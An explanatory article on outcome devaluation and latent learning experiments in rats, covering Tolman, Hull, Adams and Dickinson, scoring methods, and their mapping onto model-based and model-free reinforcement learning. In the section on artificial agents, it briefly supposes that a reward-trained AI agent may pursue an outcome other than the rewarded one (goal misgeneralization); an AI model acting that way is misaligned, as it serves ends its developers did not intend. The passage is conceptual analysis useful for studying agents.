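# Outcome devaluation tests of goal-directed and habitual control in animals and reinforcement learners

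## What separates a goal-directed action from a habit?

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to find out why an animal performs a learned action. The experimenter trains the animal to act for an outcome, such as a food pellet, then makes that outcome worthless to the animal without letting it perform the action, and then tests whether it still acts. Psychologists call the action goal-directed if it stops and a habit if it continues. The method took its present form in experiments on rats in the early 1980s and grew out of an older dispute about whether animals know what their actions lead to. Researchers have since used it with people and built computer models of its results, and the question behind it now arises for artificial agents that learn from reward.

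In the standard case, a hungry rat is placed in a chamber with a lever. Each press has some chance of delivering a little sucrose, and after a few sessions the rat presses steadily. One explanation is that the rat wants sucrose and expects pressing to bring it. Another is that repeated reward has tied pressing to the sight of the lever and the chamber, so that the lever now triggers the press and sucrose plays no part in what happens in the rat at that moment. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a philosophy lecture on action, sets out the two explanations step by step, and both predict that the rat will press. Watching more of the training does not help to tell them apart, because both also predict that the rat will press faster and earn more sucrose.

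Goal-directed actions and habits should respond differently when the sucrose loses its value. To test this, the experimenter removes the lever, lets the rat drink sucrose, and then gives it an injection that makes it ill, repeating this until the rat refuses sucrose. The lever then returns, disconnected so that the rat cannot learn anything new from pressing it. If the rat pressed because it wanted sucrose, it should now press less. If the lever itself triggers pressing, the rat should continue, because the association between lever and pressing formed while sucrose was still good and has not changed since. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that pressed less after such a treatment, and others, usually with much longer training, that kept pressing for a pellet they would have rejected if offered it.

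### Two associations, and a third kind of learning

Psychologists usually describe the two explanations as two associations. A stimulus-response association links a situation to an action. According to the "law of effect", which the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed early in the twentieth century, reward during training strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. The rat learns to press in that situation but learns nothing about sucrose. An action-outcome association (also called "response-outcome") links pressing to sucrose, so how much the rat currently values sucrose can affect whether it presses.

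Both associations belong to instrumental learning, in which the animal's own action produces the outcome. In Pavlovian learning, the outcome follows a signal whatever the animal does, and the animal comes to respond to the signal. These responses can look purposeful. A pigeon that has seen a small light come on before each delivery of food will approach the light and peck at it, although pecking does not affect whether the food comes.

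An omission schedule, under which any peck at the light cancels the food, can show that the pigeon is not pecking in order to get food. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, plot one pigeon's behavior over 40 trials on such a schedule. The pigeon pecked, lost its food, and gradually stopped. The light then came before food again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might mistakenly believe that approach brings food, a belief sustained by occasional success; chicks in an earlier experiment of this sort had still obtained food at a rate of about 30%. The timing of the pigeon's pecks counts against this explanation, because pecking returned after a run of trials in which the bird had received food by not pecking, and such a run should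 weaken a belief that pecking produces food. The record covers only one bird, though Heyes and Dickinson add that the cycle often continues indefinitely.

Much of the early evidence that animals know what their actions lead to came from rats in mazes. But as Dolan and Dayan (2013) point out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a rat that runs towards food may be showing Pavlovian approach or some special-purpose sense of space. Pressing a lever is a more arbitrary action for a rat, which is partly why the lever became the standard apparatus.

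### Belief and desire

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson gave the distinction its best-known philosophical form in a 1990 paper, *The Intentionality of Animal Action*. They argued that an action should be explained by the animal's purposes only if there is experimental evidence that it comes from two mental states combining rationally: a belief that the action causes the outcome, and a desire for that outcome. A later theory of action, *GOALIATH*, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Both are necessary, because a rat has no reason to press a lever for sucrose if it doesn't know that the lever provides sucrose, or if it no longer wants sucrose.

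A goal-directed action is one that an agent performs because it represents the action's outcome and currently values that outcome. A habit is an action that a situation triggers, regardless of the outcome's current value. Dickinson made much the same distinction in 1985. *Motivational control of habits*, a brain-imaging study, quotes his description of habits as "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus" and of goal-directed actions as dependent on "the current value of their goals".

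Each criterion has its own manipulation. Outcome devaluation tests for the desire, since it changes what the outcome is worth and leaves the lever's workings alone. Contingency degradation tests for the belief. Here the sucrose stays as good as ever, and the experimenter weakens the causal link between pressing and getting it, usually by giving sucrose away for free. The standard measure of that link, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses with human subjects, is the probability of the outcome given the action minus its probability without the action:

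ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|∼A)

Suppose a rat receives sucrose with probability 0.1 in each second when it presses, and never in a second when it doesn't. The difference between these probabilities, ΔP, is 0.1. If the experimenter then adds free sucrose with probability 0.1 to the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Sucrose still follows a press with the same probability, so a mechanism that only registers reward after pressing would detect little change, but a rat that tracks what its pressing causes should press less.

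Devaluation alone can fail to distinguish a goal-directed action from a Pavlovian response. It is nearly sufficient in the lever experiment, because a rat that presses less for devalued sucrose must somehow connect the lever with sucrose. But Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that Pavlovian responses also often weaken when the outcome loses value, even though they are insensitive to whether the response causes the outcome. A pigeon with an aversion to grain might stop pecking at a light without ever having believed that pecking brought grain. Contingency degradation and omission schedules can identify such pecking as Pavlovian.

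Researchers disagree about how much the talk of belief and desire adds. *GOALIATH* calls it "unnecessary theoretical overhead". A review of brain research, *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, bases its definition of goal-directed behaviour on the two experimental effects, and Balleine and Dezfouli also define a goal-directed action as one that is demonstrably sensitive to both manipulations. If "goal-directed" means passing the tests, then the tests cannot be wrong. Heyes and Dickinson do allow for error, because an animal's behaviour may fail to change either when it had no purpose behind it or when the experimenter manipulated the wrong thing. In their example, a researcher makes hungry rats thirsty, expects this to alter their desire for sucrose solution, sees no change in the action that earns it, and concludes that the action was never goal-directed. That would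 be a mistake, because the rats had a goal but did not yet know what it was worth to them when thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson had found that rats do adjust to the switch from hunger to thirst, provided they have previously consumed the sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty.

The definition by causes is the more useful of the two for deciding whether an agent has a goal, because it treats the test as evidence of what causes the action. Heyes and Dickinson had another reason to want demanding tests, which is that people readily see purposes in anything that behaves appropriately, even a sunflower turning to the light. An explanation by purposes means little until someone specifies the conditions under which it fails.

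Devaluation gives weaker evidence for habit than for goal-directed action. A habit is defined partly as an action triggered by the situation, and devaluation does not directly test whether the situation triggers the action. Balleine and Dezfouli observe that an animal may also fail the test because it is confused or forgetful.

An action can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. In the experiments that Dickinson reported in 1985, devaluation reduced the rats' pressing but did not abolish it. A purely habitual action should not have changed, and a purely goal-directed one should have stopped. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* resolves this puzzle by applying the distinction to the processes behind an action, so that both kinds can contribute to the same pressing. Dickinson and his colleagues had speculated that the remaining presses were habitual. *Generative Embodied Multiple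 Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), which concerns the simulation of everyday human behaviour, also notes that one action can come from either kind of control or from both jointly, and that the source is hard to infer from overt behaviour. "Goal-directed" and "habitual" are therefore best read as claims about what mostly controls an action at a given time.

### The same distinction in reinforcement learning

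Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system, animal or machine, can learn from experience to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. Its terms fit the rat fairly well. A *state* is the situation the learner is in, such as being in the chamber with the lever in reach. An *action* is something the learner can do in that state, and it may lead to another state, such as having sucrose in front of it. *Reward* is a number for how good a state is immediately. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Value* is the total reward the learner can expect in the long run from a state or action, so pressing the lever can have a high value even though pressing isn't pleasant in itself.

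An outcome is an event, such as the delivery of sucrose, and the reward is what that event is currently worth to the learner. Dolan and Dayan make the same distinction when they note that water has more utility for a thirsty animal. Devaluation changes the reward but not which states follow which actions, while contingency degradation does the reverse.

A model-free learner stores a running estimate of how much reward each action has produced in each state, or simply a tendency to repeat rewarded actions. It does not predict what an action will lead to. A model-based learner stores what leads to what, and when it has to choose, it calculates each action's value from the likely outcomes and their current worth. If sucrose is devalued, the model-based learner can therefore change its behavior before it presses again. The model-free learner has no record that its estimate came from sucrose,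 so the estimate changes only after the learner presses and gets a worse result than before.

Most of the field treats habits as model-free and goal-directed actions as model-based, and *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) uses this pairing to design a navigation system. The match is not exact. A stimulus-response habit in Thorndike's sense contains no estimate of value, only a link of some strength, and *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* cites more recent accounts in which habits grow through repetition and are not equivalent to model-free learning. But neither stimulus-response habits nor model-free learning includes a representation of the outcome, and devaluation tests can expose this.

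### Why the question arises for artificial agents

Engineers train many artificial agents by reward, so it is unclear, as with the rat, whether their behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes one kind of agent as a trial-and-error learner that keeps the moves that earn reward. It describes reward training for language models, the systems behind chatbots, as scoring a model's own outputs so that the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Both are close to the law of effect. But learning a behaviour through reward does not settle whether it is now a habit. The rat also learned to press through reward, and at least early in training it presses less once the sucrose has been devalued.

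A high score doesn't show whether an agent's actions are goal-directed or habitual. Two programs could both play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by looking up a stored move for every position and the other by searching ahead for moves that lead to a line of three. If they choose the same moves, ordinary games can't distinguish them. But if the rules change so that a line of three loses, the searching program, given the new scoring, avoids lines from its next game onwards. The other program keeps playing its stored moves and completing lines until someone rewrites its table.

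Heyes and Dickinson made a similar point about evolution. Behaviour without a purpose will look rational in the conditions that shaped it, so the only way to tell whether it has a purpose is to examine it where actions don't have their usual consequences. An artificial agent is shaped by its training. If it scores well there, it may represent and value the outcome that earned the reward, or it may have many habits that suit the training conditions. It may also be pursuing some other outcome that happened to coincide with the rewarded one, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization. If the rewarded outcome later becomes worthless, an agent that was acting for it should stop producing it as soon as it registers the change, while an agent acting from habit should continue until further training removes the habit.

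## What did Tolman's rats learn before they were rewarded?

An agent that knows where its actions lead can use that knowledge whether an outcome gains or loses value. The earliest experiments mostly tested increases in value. From the late 1920s, the American psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues at Berkeley let rats run through mazes without food, then put food at the end and watched how quickly the rats' behaviour changed. H. C. Blodgett, who published the first major experiment of this kind in 1929, named the effect latent learning, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until a change in reward or need makes it useful.

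### Food on the seventh day and on the eleventh

Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze with six T-shaped junctions. At each junction, one arm led onwards and the other was a blind alley, and entering a blind alley counted as an error. Some rats found food in the goal box at the end from the first day, and they learned the route in the usual gradual way. Others found the box empty. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a critical review of this literature, reports that the unrewarded rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. When Blodgett then put food in the box, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had eaten there all along.

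Tolman and C. H. Honzik used a longer maze, with fourteen junctions, in an experiment they published in 1930. Each rat ran once a day. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it for the first time on day 11. For the first ten days, the late-fed group was treated the same as the group that never found food. The never-fed rats improved slightly over 17 days, as the error curves in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* show. On day 12, after a single meal in the goal box, the late-fed rats did as well as those that had eaten there every day, and Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that they continued to do so.

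The law of effect does not easily explain such an abrupt drop in errors. By day 12 the always-fed rats had been rewarded eleven times and the late-fed rats only once. That one reward followed a run with many wrong turns, because the rats could not have known on day 11 that the box now held food. According to the law of effect, it should have improved their performance about as much as the always-fed group improved between its first and second days. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no reason to use it until they found food.

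### What Tolman meant by a cognitive map

Tolman contrasted this conclusion with the stimulus-response theories of the time, which he compared to a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to outgoing movements. He thought that a rat in a maze forms something like "a field map of the environment", a phrase Dolan and Dayan quote from his later paper on cognitive maps. He had already described how such knowledge would guide action in his 1932 book on purposive behaviour. *Hull frente a Tolman* (Gondra, 2002) reproduces a passage in which Tolman wrote that learning consists in discovering where each alternative response leads, and that the animal then tends to choose the response whose consequences it most wants, given its current appetites and aversions. This is close to the modern definition of a goal-directed action.

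Tolman and Honzik had some direct evidence that rats use a map of the maze. They trained rats on an elevated maze with three routes to food. The shortest and middle routes shared a stretch of track. When the rats met a block on the shared stretch, they went back and took the longest route without trying the middle one first. Rats also sometimes pause at a junction and look back and forth between the arms. Dolan and Dayan treat this as indirect evidence that rats search a map for the better option, and they note that rats that do it more are better learners.

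The evidence that rats can work out new shortcuts is weaker. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish reported that rats whose usual path was blocked chose a new path pointing towards the food, a result that many psychologists still cite as evidence for cognitive maps. Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to repeat it. Latent learning does not depend on this stronger claim, because the rats in Blodgett's maze only had to know which turn led to which place.

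### Rats that passed food when they did not need it

An experimenter can also keep the maze the same and change what the rat needs. Kenneth Spence and R. Lippitt did this in an experiment first reported in 1940, although Spence belonged to the opposing camp and was influenced mainly by Clark Hull of Yale, the leading stimulus-response theorist. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran through a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. Spence and Lippitt then made the rats that had favoured the food side thirsty and the rats that had favoured the water side hungry, so each rat had to go against its existing preference to choose correctly. The rats took the correct arm significantly often. The next day the experimenters made the hungry rats thirsty and the thirsty rats hungry, and the rats failed to switch arms.

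Spence and Lippitt's 1946 paper, which people often cite for the experiment with sated rats, reports a different experiment with a negative result. The rats were thirsty during training. They ran to the water and did not need the food in the other arm. When the experimenters later made them hungry, the rats still ran to the water side.

An experiment by E. L. Walker (1951) suggests why. Walker trained thirsty rats in a diamond-shaped maze for ten days, until 95% of them chose the water side, the same figure Croake gives for Spence and Lippitt's rats. He then removed the water and ran the rats, still thirsty, for another week. By the end of that week they chose each side equally often. When he then made them hungry, they chose the food side significantly more often than chance. They had apparently learned where the food was, but their habit of turning towards the water had hidden it. The extra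 week also gave them more visits to the food side, so the experiment does not prove that they knew this after the first ten days, but it does show how a strong habit could make an animal seem ignorant of an outcome.

R. Christie found in 1952 that rats trained hungry could find the water once they were thirsty, but rats trained thirsty could not find the food once they were hungry. In a further experiment, both groups succeeded when they had explored an elevated runway and table beforehand. H. H. Kendler (1947) found no effect in sated rats, but Croake objects that Kendler tested only twelve of them and used dry food, which the rats may not have distinguished well from water as a goal.

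The same design works with a lever. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that pressed for either water or a sodium solution while they were thirsty but not short of salt. After the experimenters deprived the rats of salt, those that had earned sodium pressed more than those that had earned water, even though pressing now produced nothing. They had learned that the solution was salty before they needed salt.

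### Shocks in the goal box

Tolman had also tried lowering the value of a goal. In an experiment he discussed in 1933, rats that had learned a path to food received electric shocks in the box where they had been eating. When they were returned to the start of the path, they ran to the box as before. If they had a map, they did not use it to avoid the shock, which counted against Tolman's own theory.

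In September 1934, at the American Psychological Association's meeting in New York, Tolman reported the opposite. This time the rats had learned the shorter route through a T-shaped maze in which screens hid the food boxes. Tolman carried them to the food box, shocked them there and returned them to the start, and most now avoided the short route. He argued that conditioning could not explain this, because the rats could not see the alleys when they were shocked, or the box when they were learning which alley to take, so nothing had directly connected the alleys with pain.

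Neal Miller, who had done his experiments at Hull's request, then proposed how a shock in the goal box could make a rat afraid in the alleys leading there. A rat chews when it eats in the goal box. With training, the alleys come to trigger a faint version of the chewing, too slight to interrupt running, which Hull called a fractional anticipatory goal response. The rat feels these small movements. If it is shocked while eating, it associates the feeling of chewing with pain, and it becomes afraid the next time the alleys trigger the faint chewing. Miller suggested that Tolman's 1933 rats had kept running because their responses in the goal box were too indistinct to produce fear in the alleys.

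Miller tested this by making the goal responses distinctive. To get food, his rats had to climb into a device and turn sharply right; to get water from another device, they had to turn left. All the rats learned to run down an alley to the food device, and they learned to use both devices away from the alley. Miller then shocked three rats while they were eating in the food device and four in the water device. The rats shocked in the food device ran much worse in the alley than those shocked in the water device. The sample was very small, but the comparison is a good one because the groups differed only in where they were shocked.

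Miller and Tolman disagreed less about the facts than their exchange suggests. Both held that something specific to the outcome is active in the rat before it reaches the box. Tolman called this an expectation, while Miller thought it was a small movement and the sensations it produces. Either account can explain why a rat avoids the path after a shock. Honzik and Tolman tried to separate the two in 1936 by varying how much of the room the rats could see. On the test, 53% of the rats succeeded with a full view, 40% with a small screen, 29% with a larger screen, and none with no view of the surroundings. They argued that an internal cue such as faint chewing should work at least as well when the rat can see little, so the decline was evidence that the rats relied on perceiving spatial relations.

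Tolman and Henry Gleitman got the clearest result in 1949, using a T-shaped maze with a different box at each end and food in both. Each day a rat chose a side on its first run, and the experimenters blocked that side on the second. After nine days the rat had eaten nine times in each box, so past reward gave it no reason to prefer either side. The experimenters then took the boxes to another room, fed the rat in one and shocked it in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back and gave the rat one run. Of 25 rats, 22 avoided the box where they had been shocked. Random choices would produce a result at least this strong in the predicted direction less than once in 10,000 experiments.

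Related work suggests that the rats adjusted in 1934 and 1949 but not in 1933 because they could more easily connect the altered box with a particular path, though no experiment varied all the differences at once. J. P. Seward (1949) let rats explore a T-shaped maze without food and then fed them in one of its two end boxes. Most went to the correct side on the test. When he removed the cues inside the maze by swapping the boxes, or the cues outside it by covering the alleys with cloth, the rats did no better than chance. Denny and Davis (1951) found no effect with boxes that Croake considers too alike. Tolman and Gleitman's rats had two distinct boxes and eighteen visits to learn where each was.

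### Were the rats rewarded all along?

Blodgett's rats may have received rewards that he had not counted. Somebody lifted each rat out of the maze at the end of a run, and if the rat disliked the maze, it would come to associate the last place it had been with relief. A rat might also find it unpleasant to be stuck in a blind alley and so learn to avoid blind alleys without any food. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1951) found evidence for this when they let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze without food or water, and the rats came to avoid the blind alleys. Philip Jensen (1957) reported in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* that this can take as little as fifteen minutes.

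A small preference of this kind could produce a sudden drop in errors if reward multiplied it. Hull's revised theory worked in roughly this way. In simplified form, the tendency to make a response now (E) is the product of how strongly the animal has learned it (H), how strong its need is (D), and how attractive the incentive is (K):

E = H × D × K

Suppose unrewarded running has given the correct turn a strength of 0.3 and the blind alley 0.2, with D and K both at 1. The two tendencies differ by only 0.1, and the rat makes many errors. If a meal in the goal box raises K to 5, the difference grows to 0.5 overnight, although the rat has learned nothing new about which way to turn. Meehl and MacCorquodale proposed a similar explanation, in which the sight of the maze came to arouse a drive for food.

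This explains Blodgett's result well, and perhaps Tolman and Honzik's, but not the experiments with two goal boxes. If a rat has learned both turns equally well, multiplying everything by a larger number will not make it go left instead of right. In Seward's experiment and in Tolman and Gleitman's, the correct side depended on what had happened to the rat in one box after it had stopped running the maze. Even if exploration is rewarding in itself, it should not favour whichever side the experimenter later picks. Hull's school could still appeal to anticipatory goal responses, but then their explanation would have to include information about the particular outcome. C. E. Buxton (1940) took rats out of the maze at various points, so that relief at leaving was not tied to the goal box, and still found latent learning.

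Jensen's own experiments are harder to reconcile with Tolman's account. Rats that had explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours made better use of it once food appeared than rats that had not. But when Jensen restricted the exploration to the true path, or used an open honeycomb maze with no blind alleys, the explorers had no advantage. He concluded that rats in such experiments mainly learn to avoid blind alleys. The honeycomb result is not decisive, because that maze had many routes to the food, so knowing its layout was less useful. Still, it suggests that some of what looked like knowledge of the layout in the longer mazes was a tendency to avoid blind alleys.

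Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the field in 1951 and sorted the experiments by design. Croake later listed positive and negative studies under the same categories, as follows.

| What the rats did first | What changed before the test | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the maze with little or no reward | Food appeared in the goal box | 6 | 2 |
| Mostly explored freely, without food | Food or shock at a goal | 9 | 2 |
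| Ran past food or water while sated | They became hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Ran while hungry or thirsty, past something they did not need | Their need switched | 6 | 11 |

These counts are rough, because Croake counts one study in the second row as positive although its result was not statistically significant, and he lists Walker's 1951 paper on both sides of the last row. But the failures clearly cluster where the rats had a strong need during training and regularly received a reward that satisfied it. Croake thinks the need distracted the rats. A habit of running to the reward would also explain the pattern, and it fits Walker's experiment better.

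The dispute ended less decisively than many textbooks describe. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the recurring claims that these experiments proved reward unnecessary for learning and that behavioural theories could not explain the results. Ritchie (1964), one of Tolman's collaborators, makes the more modest claim in his memoir *Edward Chace Tolman* that the experiments exposed confusions in the belief that learning requires reward. Researchers are still working out what the rats learned. How rats first experience a maze affects how fast they later learn about reward in it, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models this finding with a stored table of which places tend to follow which.

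### From adding value to removing it

Latent learning and outcome devaluation both test for the calculation that a model-based learner makes. With *P(o|a)* for the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and *u(o)* for what that outcome is worth now, the value of the action is:

V(a) = Σ P(o|a) × u(o)

After the agent has learned the probabilities, the outcome's value, *u(o)*, rises from about zero in a latent learning experiment and falls in a devaluation experiment. The probabilities stay the same in both. On the first test, the agent has to combine them with the outcome's new value before its action has produced the outcome at that value.

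Blodgett's design meets this requirement only loosely. His rats reached their first meal by running the maze, so the meal could also have rewarded the run. Tolman and Gleitman changed the value of the box in another room, without any running, and then gave a single test. Their experiment is therefore the closer precursor to later devaluation tests.

The direction of the change also affects what a result can show. A rat in an unrewarded maze has no rewarded habit to overcome, so latent learning can show that it has knowledge but not whether that knowledge would still control its behaviour after long practice for reward. Devaluation comes after a rewarded habit has had time to form, and the habit and the knowledge then lead to different actions. In 1946, Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats faced much the same conflict when they became hungry but kept running to water.

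## How does an outcome devaluation experiment work?

In 1981, C. D. Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the experiment on which most later devaluation experiments are modelled. Like Tolman and Gleitman, they changed the value of something rats had already learned to obtain, then observed the rats' behaviour. They used a lever instead of a maze and illness instead of shock, and they included a comparison that helps explain why the rats' behaviour changed.

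### Two foods and one lever

Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. Another kind dropped into the same chamber from time to time, whatever the rats were doing. The experimenters then took the lever away and injected some rats with lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill, after they ate the earned food, and others after they ate the free food. After a few such pairings, a rat eats much less of the food or refuses it. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it delivered nothing, and the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than the rats with an aversion to the free food.

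Feeling unwell cannot explain why rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food, because both groups had been ill. Dislike of the chamber cannot explain the difference either, because both groups had eaten in the chamber the food that later made them sick. The illness also could not have punished pressing directly, because the rats had no lever to press when they became ill.

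The rats were tested in extinction, so pressing delivered no pellets. If pressing had delivered the pellets they now disliked, the unpleasant result could have weakened a habit even in a rat that expected nothing from pressing. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor explain in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* that because the rat never receives the devalued food as a result of its action, any effect of devaluation must come from what it expects the action to bring.

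Rats learn during an extinction test that the lever no longer works, but this should affect both groups. It also means the test has to be short. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that experimenters have to reward only some of the presses during training, because animals used to a reward every time stop too quickly to give a useful measurement.

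Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the 1981 comparison differently, as one between rats that became ill after eating the pellets and rats that had the pellets and the illness at separate times. Bouton presents this "paired" and "unpaired" design as the standard one. Both groups get the same pellets and injections, but only the paired rats acquire an aversion, so only they could transfer it to the chamber where they used to eat the pellets. The comparison with a free food controls for this better. Experimenters can also keep the illness away from the chamber by feeding and injecting the rats in their home cages, as in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*.

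### Feeding an animal until it has had enough

An experimenter can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat as much of it as it wants. Rats, like people, often still want a different food after eating a lot of one, an effect called sensory-specific satiety.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice had 45 minutes of unlimited access to a flavoured food before a ten-minute test in which pressing earned nothing. On one test day they ate the flavour they had earned in training, and on another they ate a different flavour they already knew. The second day controls for fullness, which is necessary because a full animal may do less of everything. In *Sex-biased effects of outcome devaluation by sensory-specific satiety on Pavlovian-conditioned behavior*, rats responded less to a tone that signalled sucrose after they had drunk sucrose freely, but they also responded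 slightly less after drinking maltodextrin, another carbohydrate.

Satiety wears off, whereas a taste aversion may last indefinitely. Experimenters who use satiety can therefore test the same animal both when the earned food is devalued and when it is still valuable, instead of comparing two groups that may differ in other ways. However, an animal that has been through one unrewarded test is likely to press less in the next, so experimenters reverse the order of the tests for half the animals and retrain the animals between tests. The mice had to return to at least 80% of their usual rate of pressing before their second test.

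Satiety may also make habits harder to detect. Watson and colleagues note that a large meal changes how the animal feels, which may shift it from habitual to goal-directed control. Researchers who want to study habits therefore generally use taste aversion.

The same method works in a maze. Kosaki and colleagues trained 24 rats in a T-shaped maze where food pellets were always in the same arm, so a rat could find them by going to a particular place or by turning the same way each time. They then started the rats from the opposite side, where the two strategies lead to different arms. When the rats had just eaten their ordinary food, 14 went to the old place and 10 made the old turn. When they had just eaten the pellets from the maze, 6 went to the old place and 18 made the old turn. Kosaki and colleagues conclude that going to a place is goal-directed and turning is a habit. But the old turn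 also took the rats away from where the pellets had been, so some of the 18 may have been avoiding the pellets, which would also be goal-directed. Their second experiment gives better evidence that the turn was a habit. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for spatial memory, mostly made the old turn whether or not the food had lost its value.

### Turning presses into a score

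Animals press at very different rates, so researchers often convert the results of the two tests into a single score. The simplest score is the rate of pressing when the outcome is valued minus the rate when it is devalued. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a ratio instead:

devaluation index = devalued presses / (devalued presses + valued presses)

An index of 0.5 means devaluation made no difference, and an index of 0 means the animal stopped pressing for the devalued outcome. If both tests are equally long, press rates can replace press counts. The table below uses invented figures for three rats, each tested for ten minutes in each condition.

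| Invented rat | Presses per minute, outcome valued | Presses per minute, outcome devalued | Difference | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.29 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.17 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |

Rat A has the largest difference, but mainly because it presses a lot. Watson and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting difference scores for how much each animal presses overall. Devaluation reduced rat A's pressing by 60% and rat B's by 80%, and the index correctly ranks B as more sensitive. However, a few presses can change the index greatly when an animal hardly presses at all, and rat B made only five presses in its devalued test.

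The score also depends on how much of the test the researcher counts. Suppose that in the first five minutes rat A pressed 18 times a minute with the outcome valued and 6 times with it devalued. By the last five minutes it had learned that the lever did nothing, and it pressed twice a minute in both conditions. Its index would be 0.25 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, so a researcher who looked only at the second half would find no sign of goal-directed control. Watson and colleagues recommend showing how pressing changes over the whole test, which makes it harder to report only the part that supports a preferred conclusion.

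### Checking that the food has lost its value

A rat may keep pressing because the treatment didn't work and it still likes the food. Continued pressing is therefore weak evidence of habit without a consumption test, in which the experimenter offers the food and measures how much the animal eats.

But eating a food from a dish is different from working for it, so many experiments add a reacquisition test, in which the action earns the devalued food again. If the food no longer works as a reward, pressing should fall or fail to recover. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation and Induces Habitual Control in Rats* ran both kinds of lever test in one session, in which pressing earned nothing for five minutes and then earned the original food for 25 minutes. A fall in pressing during the rewarded part confirms only that the devaluation worked. It is not evidence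 of goal-directed control, because a habit would also weaken once pressing led to something unpleasant.

Balleine and colleagues needed this check to interpret a puzzling result. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the others had to do the reverse. The rats first worked for water, then earned sucrose solution in a single session. Eight rats were injected with lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately afterwards. The other eight were injected six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The two groups had responded at almost the same rates while earning the sucrose. The rats injected immediately had performed the earlier action 5.8 times a minute and the later one 6.9 times, compared with 5.5 and 6.5 for the others.

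In an extinction test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the later action less than the other group did, but the earlier action just as much. When the two actions earned sucrose again in the reacquisition test, the rats injected immediately soon reduced both. This counts against the possibility that they had only a mild aversion, strong enough to affect one action but not both. Until these rats received the sucrose again, its loss of value had affected only the action closest to it.

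### Two actions for two outcomes

In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported a stronger form of the devaluation experiment. Each rat learned two actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other earned sucrose solution. The experimenters then paired one of these outcomes with illness and tested the rats without any reward. The rats did less of the action that had earned the devalued outcome and continued with the other.

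In an experiment with a single lever, the experimenter has to compare rats that have had different treatments, or the same rat on different days. Colwill and Rescorla could compare two actions by the same rat, in the same chamber and after the same illness. A rat that felt unwell, was less hungry or disliked the chamber should have done less of both actions. To reduce only one, the rat must have learned which action produced which outcome. In later experiments, rats could reduce just one action even when the outcomes differed only in an unimportant flavour. They also did more of an action when the flavour it produced had gained value by being paired with sucrose.

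A Pavlovian explanation is still possible because the lever and the chain are different objects, and a rat might stay away from the one it associates with the food that made it ill. Experimenters could avoid this problem by using a single rod that the rat pushes left for one outcome and right for the other.

Training animals to perform two actions for two outcomes is the best way to show that a rat has a goal, but it is less useful for studying habits. Watson and colleagues report that animals trained this way remain sensitive to devaluation, even after the long training that can turn a single action into a habit.

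### Why a rat may have to taste the food again

Experiments on hunger help explain why the rats did not reduce the earlier action. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats that had pressed for food pellets while hungry were given an extinction test when they were no longer hungry. They pressed as much as rats that were still hungry, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry.

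The same is true when a food becomes more valuable. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press for a food that was new to them. When the rats were later made hungry, only those that had already tried the food while hungry pressed more.

Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. On their account, a rat has to learn from experience how good a food is when the rat is hungry and when it is full, rather than working out the food's value from how hungry it is. It then presses according to the value it has learned. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list similar findings for thirst, drug states, warmth and sex.

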